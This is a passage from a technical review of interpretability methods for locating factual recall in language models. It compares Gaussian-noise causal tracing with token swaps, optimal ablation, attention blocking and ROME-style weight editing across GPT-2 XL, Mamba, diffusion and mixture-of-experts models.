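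To see how the common part could affect the maps, suppose a model has two parts. The landmark part responds to any landmark by adding 4 to the logit of each of ten cities, including "Paris" and "Rome". The city part adds another 4 to the logit of the landmark's city. A hundred other tokens stay at 0. Noise turns off both parts, while swapping in the Colosseum leaves the landmark part unchanged and makes the city part add its 4 to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

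| Part restored | Effect on P(Paris), noise | Effect on P(Paris), swap | Normalised logit difference, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark part | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| City part | 0.32 | 0.82 | 1 |

The landmark part appears only in the noise map when measured by probability, but it disappears from both maps when measured by logit difference because it raises the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" equally. So this simple version of the explanation can't account for the weaker peak under symmetric token replacement (STR), which Zhang and Nanda found with both metrics.

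The common part could still matter indirectly. Suppose attention collects the city from "Tower" only if the state there carries a mark identifying it as a landmark. The middle MLPs supply this mark and 1 of the 4 logits that favour the correct city. The other 3 reach "Tower" by other routes. Noise destroys the mark and half of those 3 logits, so the logit difference falls to 0. Restoring the MLPs brings back the mark, so attention can collect their 1 logit and the 1.5 that survived the noise, for a score of 2.5/4, or about 0.63. After a swap, the Colosseum supplies the mark, so restoring the MLPs only moves 1 logit from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit difference rises from −4 to −2 out of a gap of 8, for a score of 0.25.

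The noise peak is 2.5 times as high in this case, even though the model works normally throughout. For this to happen, noise must leave some information about the tower intact while destroying the information that it is a landmark, and nobody has shown that noise does this in GPT-2 XL.

### Swapping in another kind of subject

Replacing the landmark with a different type of subject would help distinguish this explanation from the off-distribution one. For example, "The Prime Minister is in" has the same number of words as "The Eiffel Tower is in" but contains no landmark. This swap removes what the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum share, as noise does, while still giving the model a natural input, as STR does.

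A researcher could restore the same window of middle MLPs at the last subject token after each corruption and measure the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". The two explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Landmark swapped for landmark | Landmark swapped for another type | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise also removes shared information | Low peak | High peak | High peak |
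| Noise puts the model off-distribution | Low peak | Low peak | High peak |

A result between the two would suggest that both contribute. The swap across types also makes a fairer comparison with noise than STR does, because the two scores should have similar denominators. A subject such as "The Prime Minister" has no fixed link to Paris or Rome, so over many such subjects the corrupted logit difference should average about zero, as it probably does under noise.

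A high peak after swapping in a subject of a different type would be stronger evidence than a low one. The peak could be low even if the MLPs supplied everything they normally do, because the patched run would combine a tower's MLP outputs with a state that otherwise represents a politician, and later components might not use that mixture. Testing many types of replacement would help, since one odd combination would be a less likely explanation if the peak were low for all of them.

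Zhang and Nanda's 145 pairs would allow a quick first check, because some, such as the Schreckhorn and Afghanistan, already combine subjects of somewhat different types. If shared information explains the gap, these pairs should have higher peaks than pairs of two athletes or two products.

The nearest evidence comes from the Latin trigger phrase in Gaperon. Replacing the phrase with common English words, which share neither its meaning nor its type, gave almost the same recovery from layer 7 on as corrupting it with noise. This mildly favours the shared-information explanation, but the experiment restored the whole residual stream, whereas the dispute about factual recall concerns windows of MLPs.

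### Deletion and spoofing

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson point out that replacing a value can add something as well as remove something. They study ablation, which means replacing a component's value to find out how much the model depends on it, and they distinguish two ways this can harm the model.

Deletion removes information that the model would have used. Spoofing inserts false information. The new value can make the model treat the input as a different input, or it can conflict with what the rest of the model represents and produce a state unlike any that occurred in training.

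Li and Janson give an example with two possible inputs, each with its own label, and a model that relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is deleted, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured as KL divergence from the original output, is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the component is instead spoofed, meaning it takes its value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

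STR spoofs by design. Swapping in the Colosseum gives the model evidence for "Rome", and restored activations have to compete with that evidence. Noise is closer to deletion, since no particular city replaces Paris. But a noisy embedding isn't neutral, because the model never learned to treat it as a missing name. If the first layers turn it into something misleading, noise also spoofs, by adding information that conflicts with the original fact.

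This distinction differs from the usual worry about leaving the training distribution. Li and Janson argue that this worry is too broad for activations inside a model. A neuron's value can almost be predicted from the others in its layer, so nearly any intervention creates a combination the model has never produced. The combination matters only if it changes what later layers do, and even a natural value can mislead the model if it belongs to another input, which is called spoofing. STR therefore keeps activations natural but is prone to spoofing.

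### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson also classify ablations by whether the replacement depends on the original input. In a total ablation, the replacement $R$ is statistically independent of the input $X$, so it can't reveal anything about it. In a partial ablation, $R$ can depend on $X$. Their scheme covers any component, including the embeddings of a subject:

| Replacement for the subject's embeddings | Kind | What the model receives |
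|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Total | The same vector for every subject |
| The average embedding | Total | The same vector for every subject |
| Embeddings from an independently drawn prompt | Total | Usually another subject, or part of another sentence |
| The original plus Gaussian noise (GN) | Partial | A vector that still resembles the original |
| A matched subject (STR) | Partial | A real subject chosen to suit the original |
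| A learned constant | Total | One vector, trained to do as little harm as possible |

Noise is a partial corruption because the result still contains the original embedding. At three standard deviations, the noisy and original embeddings have an estimated cosine of 0.32. STR is also partial, because the choice of "The Colosseum" depends on the prompt being about a landmark. In Zhang and Nanda's dataset each subject has a fixed partner, so anyone with the list could recover the original from its replacement. The model doesn't have the list, so in practice it can use only the information that the two subjects share.

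Whether a replacement is a total or partial ablation depends on the set of prompts considered. Replacing one athlete with another at random is a total ablation within a set of prompts about athletes, because the new name carries no information about the original one. Within a larger set that also includes landmarks and companies, the same replacement is partial, because it still indicates that the original subject was an athlete. Sharma and colleagues came close to a total ablation within each relation in Mamba, since they drew the new subject at random and required only that its answer be different.

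Neither kind is better for every purpose. Li and Janson write that partial ablation with a matched prompt may have been the best earlier way to isolate deletion, because the shared words prevent many conflicts. But it needs prompts with parallel tokens, which don't always exist. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so a patch at a given position would insert information about a different word. Reversing the order of two directions, such as "turn left" and "walk forward", causes a similar mismatch.

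### Resampling as a test of an explanation

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turned resample ablation into a general method for testing explanations of what a network does. An explanation implies that certain activations can be resampled without changing the model's behaviour, so the researcher resamples them and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated text, and to a model that classifies whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. For factual recall, a test could go like this:

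1. The hypothesis is that the middle MLPs at the last subject token affect the answer only through the city they encode.
2. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and replaces those MLP outputs with the ones from "The Louvre Museum is in". Both are in Paris, so by the hypothesis the exchange should make no difference.
3. For any activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, the researcher inserts a value from a randomly chosen prompt.
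4. If the model still answers "Paris" about as well as before, the hypothesis passes. If not, those activations carry something that the hypothesis leaves out.

Exchanging the MLP outputs of two Paris landmarks tests whether the city is the information in those outputs that matters for recall. This is a more specific claim than the one causal tracing tests, because restoring the MLP outputs in a corrupted run shows only that they carry something useful.

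Resampling is favored partly because replacing activations with zeros or averages has problems. An average activation may not resemble any activation the model actually produces. If real activations lie on a ring, for example, their average lies in the empty middle. The effect on performance can also be arbitrary. Suppose a module's average value happens to make a model's numerical predictions larger. Inserting that average improves predictions on data where the model usually guesses too low and worsens them where it guesses too high, even if the module is irrelevant to both kinds of data.

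Fixed values also remove variation that the model may depend on. A model might normally use modules M1 and M2 but switch to M3 when M2 outputs zero, because it was trained with dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero. Replacing M2's output with zero would then barely reduce the model's performance, making M2 look irrelevant. Resampling M2's output would reduce performance, because the model would use the wrong value instead of switching to M3.

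I think both results are correct, but they address different questions. The first shows that the model can manage without M2, and the second shows that it also uses whatever M2 outputs. A researcher who claims that M2 doesn't matter should want the second result, spoofing included, because changing an irrelevant module shouldn't affect the answer, however misleading the new value is. A researcher measuring how much the model would lose without M2's information needs to separate that loss from the harm of a false value, so in that case spoofing is a measurement error.

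Resampling also does more harm when the prompts are less similar. Li and Janson found relatively low loss on the task about wars and years, where all prompts share one template, and relatively high loss on the indirect-object task, where sentence structure varies. They attribute the difference to inserted activations that represent the wrong word for their position, a mismatch that has little to do with how the model solves either task.

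### The replacement that does the least damage

Optimal ablation avoids some of this by learning the replacement. Li and Janson replace a component's value with one constant for all prompts, chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible on average.

Let $M(X)$ be the model's normal output and $M(X,r)$ its output when the component has the value $r$. The average harm of a fixed value is

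$$g(r)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,r),\,M(X)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, usually the KL divergence between the two outputs. The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value of $r$ that minimises $g$.

No total ablation does less damage than this, and the proof is short. A total ablation draws its replacement $R$ independently of the prompt. For any particular draw $r$, the prompts are therefore still a typical sample, and the average harm is $g(r)$. Averaging over the draws gives

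$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[g(R)\big]\;\ge\;g(a^*)$$

because an average can't be lower than the minimum. The argument covers zeros, averages and resampling. It fails for noise and for matched swaps, whose replacements depend on the prompt and can therefore suit it better than any constant could.

In a softer version of the example with two inputs, the model normally gives the right label a probability of 0.99. Resampling picks the correct input half of the time, with no loss, and the wrong one half of the time, with a loss of 4.5, so the average loss is 2.25. A constant that makes the model give each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.64. Neither replacement contains any information about the input, so the extra loss of 1.6 under resampling comes from misleading the model.

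There is no general formula for the optimal constant, so Li and Janson approximate it by starting from the average activation and improving it with gradient descent. The average would be optimal if the rest of the model were linear and the loss were squared distance, but transformers are far from linear.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small with the indirect-object task. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately and measured how far the output moved from the original. The third column below gives the loss under optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss under each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from a matched swap, which replaces the old names with random new ones.

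| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with matched swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched swap | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, the choice of replacement value, rather than the missing information, accounts for about 89% of the loss under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resample ablation. Studies that use these methods to measure a component's importance may mostly be measuring the error that the replacement value introduces.

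For the median component, the matched swap is almost as mild as the optimal constant, but its average loss across components is more than eight times as high, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. These are plausibly the components that carry the names, since swapping them makes the model output a wrong name, while a constant can only make its prediction less certain.

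A trained constant might do part of the task itself, or activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson accept that this can happen, but think it is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many unused mechanisms. They also tested this with circuits, which are small sets of connections between components. They kept one circuit active and trained constants to replace whatever would have passed through the other connections. On the indirect-object task, circuits found by their search had an average loss of 0.176, compared with 2.723 for random circuits of similar size, so training the constants wasn't enough to make arbitrary parts of the model perform the task. They used 200 training steps in this test instead of the usual 10,000, but write that more training generally helped the random circuits little.

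### Tracing facts with a learned subject

To apply the idea to causal tracing, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a learned constant instead of adding noise. They used the 2022 work's prompts that the model completes correctly, plus similar ones from later research. They trained the constants on 60% of the prompts and compared both methods on the remaining 40%.

On these test prompts, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered it to 12.3% and the learned constants lowered it to 8.7%. The probability may be higher under noise because a noisy embedding still carries some information about the subject. A clear gap would be evidence of this if the constants had been trained to keep the probability as high as possible, since by the proof above only a replacement that depends on the subject could do better. But the gap is only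 weak evidence here, because Li and Janson trained their constants to help the model once a component was restored.

They measured each effect as the share of the lost probability that a patch recovers:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{patched}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{clean}}]-\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{corrupted}}]}$$

Raising the answer's probability above its clean value does not increase a patch's score, and negative scores count as zero. The published formula takes a minimum with zero where it needs a maximum. The experiments restored attention or MLP outputs in windows of one, five and nine layers, at the last subject token, at all subject tokens, or at the end of the prompt.

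The learned replacement concentrated the effect of attention at the subject as well as at the end of the prompt. With windows of nine attention layers at all subject tokens, noise gave slightly positive effects throughout layers 0 to 30, while the learned replacement gave strong effects in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. The effects in the early layers make sense if attention combines the parts of a name there. The effects in the later layers are harder to explain with the 2022 hypothesis that attention matters mainly at the end of the prompt.

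The results for MLPs bear more directly on the disputed peak. These are the effects of restoring five MLP outputs together:

| Position restored | Noise | Learned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| All subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

The two methods give nearly the same result when the patch covers the whole subject. At the last subject token alone, the effect as a share of the total drop in probability is 1.7 times as large with noise as with token replacement. The total drop was smaller with noise, 18.3 points against 21.9, so in percentage points the effects are about 3.5 and 2.4, a ratio of 1.5. Zhang and Nanda found a difference in the same direction with STR, but theirs was larger, a factor of two to five.

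Under noise, the last subject token alone accounts for 57% of the effect of the whole subject, but with the learned replacement it accounts for only 32%. Li and Janson take these numbers as some evidence against the claim that this token is a uniquely important site for the MLPs in layers 10 to 20. The numbers bear on that claim about the middle layers only if the effects come from windows there, rather than from windows that include the first MLP.

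Zhang and Nanda's swap, by contrast, gave the last subject token more weight relative to the middle ones than noise did. The two studies add up the effects differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the two alternatives to noise changed the last token's weight in opposite directions, so it's hard to say that noise simply overstates or understates that weight.

The error bars in Li and Janson's plots extend two standard errors either way. Li and Janson computed them from the variation between test prompts, using a formula that accounts for the effect being a ratio of two averages. The bars don't include variation from retraining the constants. The lower effect at the last subject token is more striking because training gave the learned replacement an advantage that noise didn't have.

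These results suggest that neither the loss of shared information nor an unnatural input is enough on its own to explain the gap between noise and STR. The learned replacement uses one constant for landmarks, athletes and companies alike, so it can't preserve what two landmarks share. It presumably doesn't match any real token's embedding either. Yet it doesn't produce a peak like the one noise produces at the last subject token. That peak seems to depend on something more specific to noise, such as misleading outputs from the MLPs that receive it, or traces of the original subject that a restored MLP can make usable again.

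## Which parts of the localization claim hold without noise?

The height of the middle-layer peak depends on how researchers damage the subject. Some experiments on factual recall avoid this problem because they leave the subject's embeddings alone. They run an ordinary prompt and cut a connection inside the model, cancel what some layers add, or change the weights. With their help, we can test the 2022 hypothesis as four separate claims:

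1. The last subject token matters more than the rest of the name.
2. The early-to-middle layers at that token matter most.
3. MLPs matter more than attention there.
4. The weights of those MLPs store the fact.

### Cutting connections inside the model

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. It left the prompts intact but stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions.

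An attention head scores every position it can attend to, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so no information passes through that head's connection between the two positions. The information could still pass in another layer or through a position in between. To limit this, Geva and colleagues blocked the connection in several adjacent layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

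Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is in the city of") therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt before information about the subject. This agrees with the late site in causal tracing, where attention had the largest effect.

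The intervention is fairly mild. The remaining attention weights still add up to one, so each head outputs a mix of vectors the model actually computed, though not in the usual proportions.

### The last subject token

Geva and colleagues also examined what each attention layer adds at the end of the prompt. They converted the added vector into scores over the vocabulary, as the model does with its final state, and checked whether the top token was the model's answer. They call a match an extraction event. These are the shares of prompts with at least one such event in GPT-2 XL:

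| Positions hidden from the end of the prompt | Prompts with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% |
| Last subject token only | 37.7% |
| The end of the prompt itself | 39.4% |
| All other non-subject tokens | 42.1% |

Hiding only the last subject token causes a loss of 30.5 percentage points, about 80% of the loss from hiding the whole subject. But hiding the end of the prompt from itself causes almost as large a loss, so a large loss alone doesn't show that a position is special. Hiding one of the other subject tokens alone would be a better comparison, but the published results don't include it.

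The model's computations at each position are more informative. Geva and colleagues converted the state at the last subject token into vocabulary scores and took the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured the attributes rate, the share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This rate rose to nearly 50% at the last subject token. In the middle and upper layers, it was much lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the end of the prompt. The conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers, but this shouldn't matter much when comparing positions at the same layer.

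Sharma and colleagues adapted the blocking experiment to Mamba. Since Mamba has no attention connections to cut, they replaced what one position passes on to all later positions with an average over ordinary text. Blocking the last subject token did the most harm around layers 20 and 21. From layer 30 on, the effect followed the same curve as blocking the whole subject but was weaker. They suggest that "Eiffel", for example, identifies the landmark better than "Tower" does, so blocking "Tower" doesn't remove all the information about the subject.

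They had attributed the early site to processing text in order. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides a test of that explanation, because every position in a masked diffusion model can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so "Eiffel" can receive information from "Tower". One of the models, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited the site, but another, LLaDA, was trained from scratch.

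Noise tracing still found the early site at the last subject token in LLaDA, as did a noise-free method that multiplies each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log probability. Left-to-right processing therefore can't be the only reason for the site. It may make the site stronger, though, since the peak was much lower in LLaDA than in the comparable Llama model, even for facts that both models recalled with similar confidence.

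One exception is DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model with 355 million parameters, where noise tracing peaked at the first subject token. Results from gradient methods also differ. The integrated gradients that Meng and colleagues tried in 2022 didn't highlight the last subject token at all. This may be because they looked at individual example prompts, while the diffusion study averaged over many facts.

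The claim about the last subject token holds without noise on average across facts, and subject swaps also support it. It doesn't hold for every name, and it doesn't mean that the other subject tokens are unimportant, as Li and Janson's results with a learned replacement show.

### The early-to-middle layers

The blocking experiment sets an upper limit on the layers where recall can happen. If the model moves information about the subject to the end of the prompt in the middle-to-upper layers, anything it adds at "Tower" after those layers comes too late to affect the answer.

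To find out which layers supply the information before this point, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten adjacent MLPs at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88% on average. The embeddings can't supply most of the attributes, because even the best token in each name averaged only 19.3% before the first layer. Geva and colleagues conclude that the lower MLPs matter as well as the middle ones that Meng and colleagues emphasised.

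Setting outputs to zero avoids noisy embeddings, but a zero vector is an unusual output for an MLP, and it changes the sum that every later layer at that position receives. Li and Janson's tests of ablation suggest that much of the damage may come from the zeros themselves. The lowest windows also include GPT-2's unusually influential first MLP. So the 88% drop shows that the model needs the early MLPs to build a useful state at "Tower", but not that they supply 88% of the facts about the tower.

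In another test, Geva and colleagues replaced the subject-position states that later attention layers receive with the states from an early layer. These states came from the same prompt, so the test needed neither noise nor zeros. The replacement made extraction events up to 50% less frequent. Doing the same at the non-subject positions had a weaker effect, so the layers in between contribute more to extraction at the subject positions than in the rest of the prompt.

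*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* directly compares a noise trace with methods that don't use noise. In LLaDA and Dream, it ranks the layers by how much their MLPs matter at the last subject token, first with noise tracing and then with two other methods. One is the gradient method. The other sets ten adjacent MLP outputs to zero and measures how far the answer's log probability falls. These are the rank correlations with the noise trace, where 1 means an identical order:

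| Method | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MLP outputs set to zero | 0.95 | 0.98 |

All three methods give the most weight to the early-to-middle layers, which is good evidence that noise doesn't create this pattern. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the height of a peak, which is where Gaussian noise and token replacement differ. Two curves that fall at every layer have a rank correlation of 1, even if one falls by 1% from the first layer to the last and the other falls by 99%.

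High correlations are also easier to get here than they look, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers. This makes the curves smooth and leaves few independent measurements. The comparison covers only two diffusion models and excludes GPT-2 XL, where the dispute began.

The broad claim about layers holds without noise. The state at the last subject token becomes useful in the early-to-middle layers, before attention collects information from it. The narrower claim that recall is concentrated around layer 17 of GPT-2 XL has little support without noise. Cancelling MLPs also implicates lower layers, and Zhang and Nanda found no clear peak around layer 17 when they replaced tokens.

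### MLPs or attention?

Geva and colleagues found that cancelling attention outputs at the last subject token lowered the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL by less than 30%, while cancelling early MLP outputs lowered it by about 88%. The trend was similar in GPT-J. Setting MLP outputs to zero may do more damage just because they are larger vectors, so the ratio between the two drops is only a rough measure of relative importance. The result still agrees with noise tracing, as do the early MLP effects that Sharma and colleagues found in Pythia after swapping the subject.

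The results for newer models are less uniform. Choe and colleagues used noise in two of their three tests. In the third, they set the outputs of five adjacent layers at the last subject token to zero, then counted how many of the model's 50 highest-rated tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Like Geva and colleagues' work, this test measures related words rather than the correct answer's probability.

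| Study | Intervention | Models | Larger early role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Zeros | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | MLPs |
| Choe and colleagues | Noise | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | MLPs |
| Choe and colleagues | Noise | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention |
| Choe and colleagues | Zeros | Llama 3.1 8B | MLPs |
| Choe and colleagues | Zeros | Llama 3.2 3B | Attention |
| Choe and colleagues | Zeros | Most Qwen2.5 models | Attention |
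| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Noise | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | MLPs |

Choe and colleagues present the difference as one between model families, but Llama 3.2 3B doesn't fit that pattern. Its noise trace showed a clear role for MLPs and none for attention, yet it lost the most related words when Choe and colleagues cancelled early attention. The disagreement over Qwen is also smaller than it looks, because their appendix describes early effects from both components across the Qwen family, as the diffusion study does for Qwen2.5-7B.

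Attention could be necessary at "Tower" without recalling any facts, because only attention can carry information about "Eiffel" to that position. Few models could name the city from "Tower" alone, so setting early attention to zero may prevent the model from recognising the landmark, even if the MLPs perform the whole lookup.

This would also help explain why putting corrupted values back into the early attention layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the effect of a restored state by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the most important MLPs. Choe and colleagues argue that information can get around a blocked attention layer. But if they restored the state after attention had already combined the name's tokens, the model would no longer need those layers.

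One way to separate these explanations is to test single-token subjects, because attention then has no name to put together. If cancelling attention at the subject still removed most of the related words from Qwen's predictions, early attention would probably be retrieving facts.

Even in GPT-2 XL, attention helps select the answer rather than just copying a finished one. Geva and colleagues found that when an attention layer extracted the right answer, that answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the vocabulary in the state at the last subject token, and attention moved it to first. So the MLPs at "Tower" seem to assemble a lot of information about the landmark, from which later attention selects the city.

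The claim that MLPs matter more than attention at the last subject token is well supported for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and it probably holds for most Llama models. It remains open for Qwen because none of these studies compares the two in Qwen using a subject swap, which would avoid both noise and zeroing.

### Do the weights there store the fact?

Meng and colleagues tested their claim about weights with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k$ is the vector inside the MLP when the model processes the last subject token. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME searches for an output $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes the matrix to

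$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,b^\top, \qquad b^\top k = 1$$

The edited matrix maps the key to the new value, since $W'k = Wk + (v^* - Wk) = v^*$. ROME sets $b$ so that the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

Edits like this work well in layers with large average tracing effects, which looks like evidence that those layers store facts. Hase and colleagues tested the connection one fact at a time. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact.

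They edited each of the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J at several layers, from the first to the last. They scored an edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase, and compared this with the noise trace at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. They also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor could explain:

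| Used to predict editing success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These numbers partly reflect a ceiling effect. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The 94.7% probably comes mostly from the failures at layer 28, where an edit can hardly succeed because no attention layer follows to carry the changed state at "Tower" to the end of the prompt. The ceiling isn't a full explanation, though, because Hase and colleagues found no better relation when they scored edits by how well the changes carried over to paraphrases or left facts about similar subjects unchanged.

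Noise does not explain the poor match either. Hase and colleagues also located facts by setting activations to zero, and the results again failed to predict where editing would work. They then tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with ROME and three other methods. Adding the tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the layer alone.

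The clearest relation appeared when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J to give the right answer despite a noisy subject. They attribute this relation to the noisy input, which causal tracing also uses. The trace may therefore partly reflect how GPT-J handles noise, although the trace explained only about 3% of the variation even in this case.

An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the original fact, because the new signal can outweigh the old one. Suppose the output of the MLP at layer 17 at the token "Tower" normally raises the eventual logit of "Paris" by 3. An edit at layer 5 that raises "Rome" by 10 will change the answer, even though the weights at layer 17 still raise "Paris" by 3. The edit needs only an input that identifies the subject and a path to the output, and many layers have both whether or not they store the fact. Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation,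 in which many layers could store a given fact but only some do.

Sharma and colleagues found the same flexibility in Mamba. They used ROME to edit each of three matrices, testing 2,000 CounterFact facts, and all three scored high across a range of early and middle layers. Editing the matrix that writes each block's output worked best. For this matrix and the one that feeds the gate, performance dropped after about layer 43, close to layer 46, after which restoring the state at the last subject token stopped having an effect. The limit on editing may therefore reflect when later positions stop collecting information from the subject rather than where the fact is stored.

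In diffusion models, too, the layers and tokens that tracing ranks highest are not always the best ones to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the tracing ranking of layers closely matched their ranking by edit success in LLaDA (a rank correlation of 0.98), but much less so in Dream (0.33), where edits still worked in layers above those that tracing picked out. In DiffuGPT-m, tracing peaked at the first subject token, but edits succeeded more often at the last subject token (91%) than at the first (62%).

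### An edit through an unused direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes another way an edit could succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact. The paper studies patches that copy only one direction of an activation from one prompt to another.

Suppose, for example, that the vector inside an MLP is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. The MLP's second matrix, $W = (0, 1)$, passes on only the second coordinate, which favours "Paris" when positive and "Rome" when negative. The MLP therefore outputs 0 for both landmarks and provides no information about their locations, so copying the Colosseum's whole vector into the Eiffel Tower prompt changes nothing.

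Now copy only the part along the diagonal direction, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Eiffel Tower has a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along it and the Colosseum has $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched vector is

$$(1,0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,-1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, a value neither landmark produces, and the MLP pushes the model towards "Rome". The diagonal combines the first coordinate, which distinguishes the landmarks but has no effect, with the second, which has an effect but is normally zero. This is another of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues warn about.

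A rank-one edit can do the same thing permanently. Changing $W$ from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) makes the MLP output −1 for the ordinary Eiffel Tower vector. With only two coordinates, the edit also moves the Colosseum towards "Paris", but a real MLP has thousands of coordinates and so more room to avoid such side effects. Makelov and colleagues prove that for any patch along one direction, some rank-one edit gives the same MLP output at the patched token.

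They tested this in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, they trained a direction at the last subject token to switch the answer from one subject's to the other's. Patching along these directions often switched the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the second matrix ignores, as it would in the example. Copying the full vector inside a single MLP had a negligible effect. Replacing the patches with equivalent weight edits left the model's predictions almost unchanged.

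This could explain what Hase and colleagues observed. But it shows only that an edit can work this way, not that ROME's edits usually do. Makelov and colleagues trained their directions on single pairs of facts, and found that the illusion is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Copying one MLP's full vector had a negligible effect, but that doesn't prove the MLP stores nothing, since a fact spread over many layers would give the same result.

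Attention weights may contribute too. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head directly linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. They identified about 150 such heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly between layers 24 and 45, well above the tracing peak at the subject. These percentages are approximate because the method applies each head to token embeddings instead of the richer states it normally receives.

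The storage claim is therefore the weakest of the four. The early-to-middle MLPs probably hold some of the model's information about a subject, since cancelling them removes many related words from its state. But neither tracing nor successful editing shows that their weights store a particular fact, and attention heads may hold part of it.

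## Which corruption do researchers use now, and how should one choose?

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda recommended symmetric token replacement "whenever possible". They kept Gaussian noise as an alternative for prompts whose tokens have no close counterpart or don't line up. Researchers still used noise in 2025 and 2026, sometimes where token replacement looks feasible.

### Facts in mixture-of-experts models

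In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced facts in models that have many MLPs, called experts, in each layer instead of one. A router picks a few experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token, while Mixtral 8x7B has 8 and uses 2. They asked whether a single expert is responsible when restoring a layer's combined expert output brings back a fact.

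They added noise of three standard deviations to the subject and measured logit difference. They restored activations only at the last token of the prompt, so their results apply only to the late site. For each model, they collected 256 facts, used half to choose a layer and an expert, and tested the choice on the other half, which guards against picking a layer that scored highest by chance.

In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the test facts, and one expert in that layer accounted for about half of the increase. In Mixtral, the chosen expert helped less than the other active expert, and the effect depended on the pair. Lu and colleagues had chosen layer 19, but layer 21 did slightly better on the test facts, so they describe a band of layers rather than a single one.

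Lu and colleagues don't say why they chose noise, but it let them use CounterFact as it is. Each record already includes a false answer, which they used for the logit difference, so they didn't need a second prompt. They didn't try another corruption, though they could probably have swapped in another subject whose correct answer is the listed false one. Since they patched only the last token of the prompt, the two names wouldn't have needed to be the same length.

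They did vary the amount of noise, keeping the Qwen3 expert fixed. The last column divides the average gain by the average drop:

| Noise, in standard deviations | Drop in logit difference | Gain from the expert | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% |
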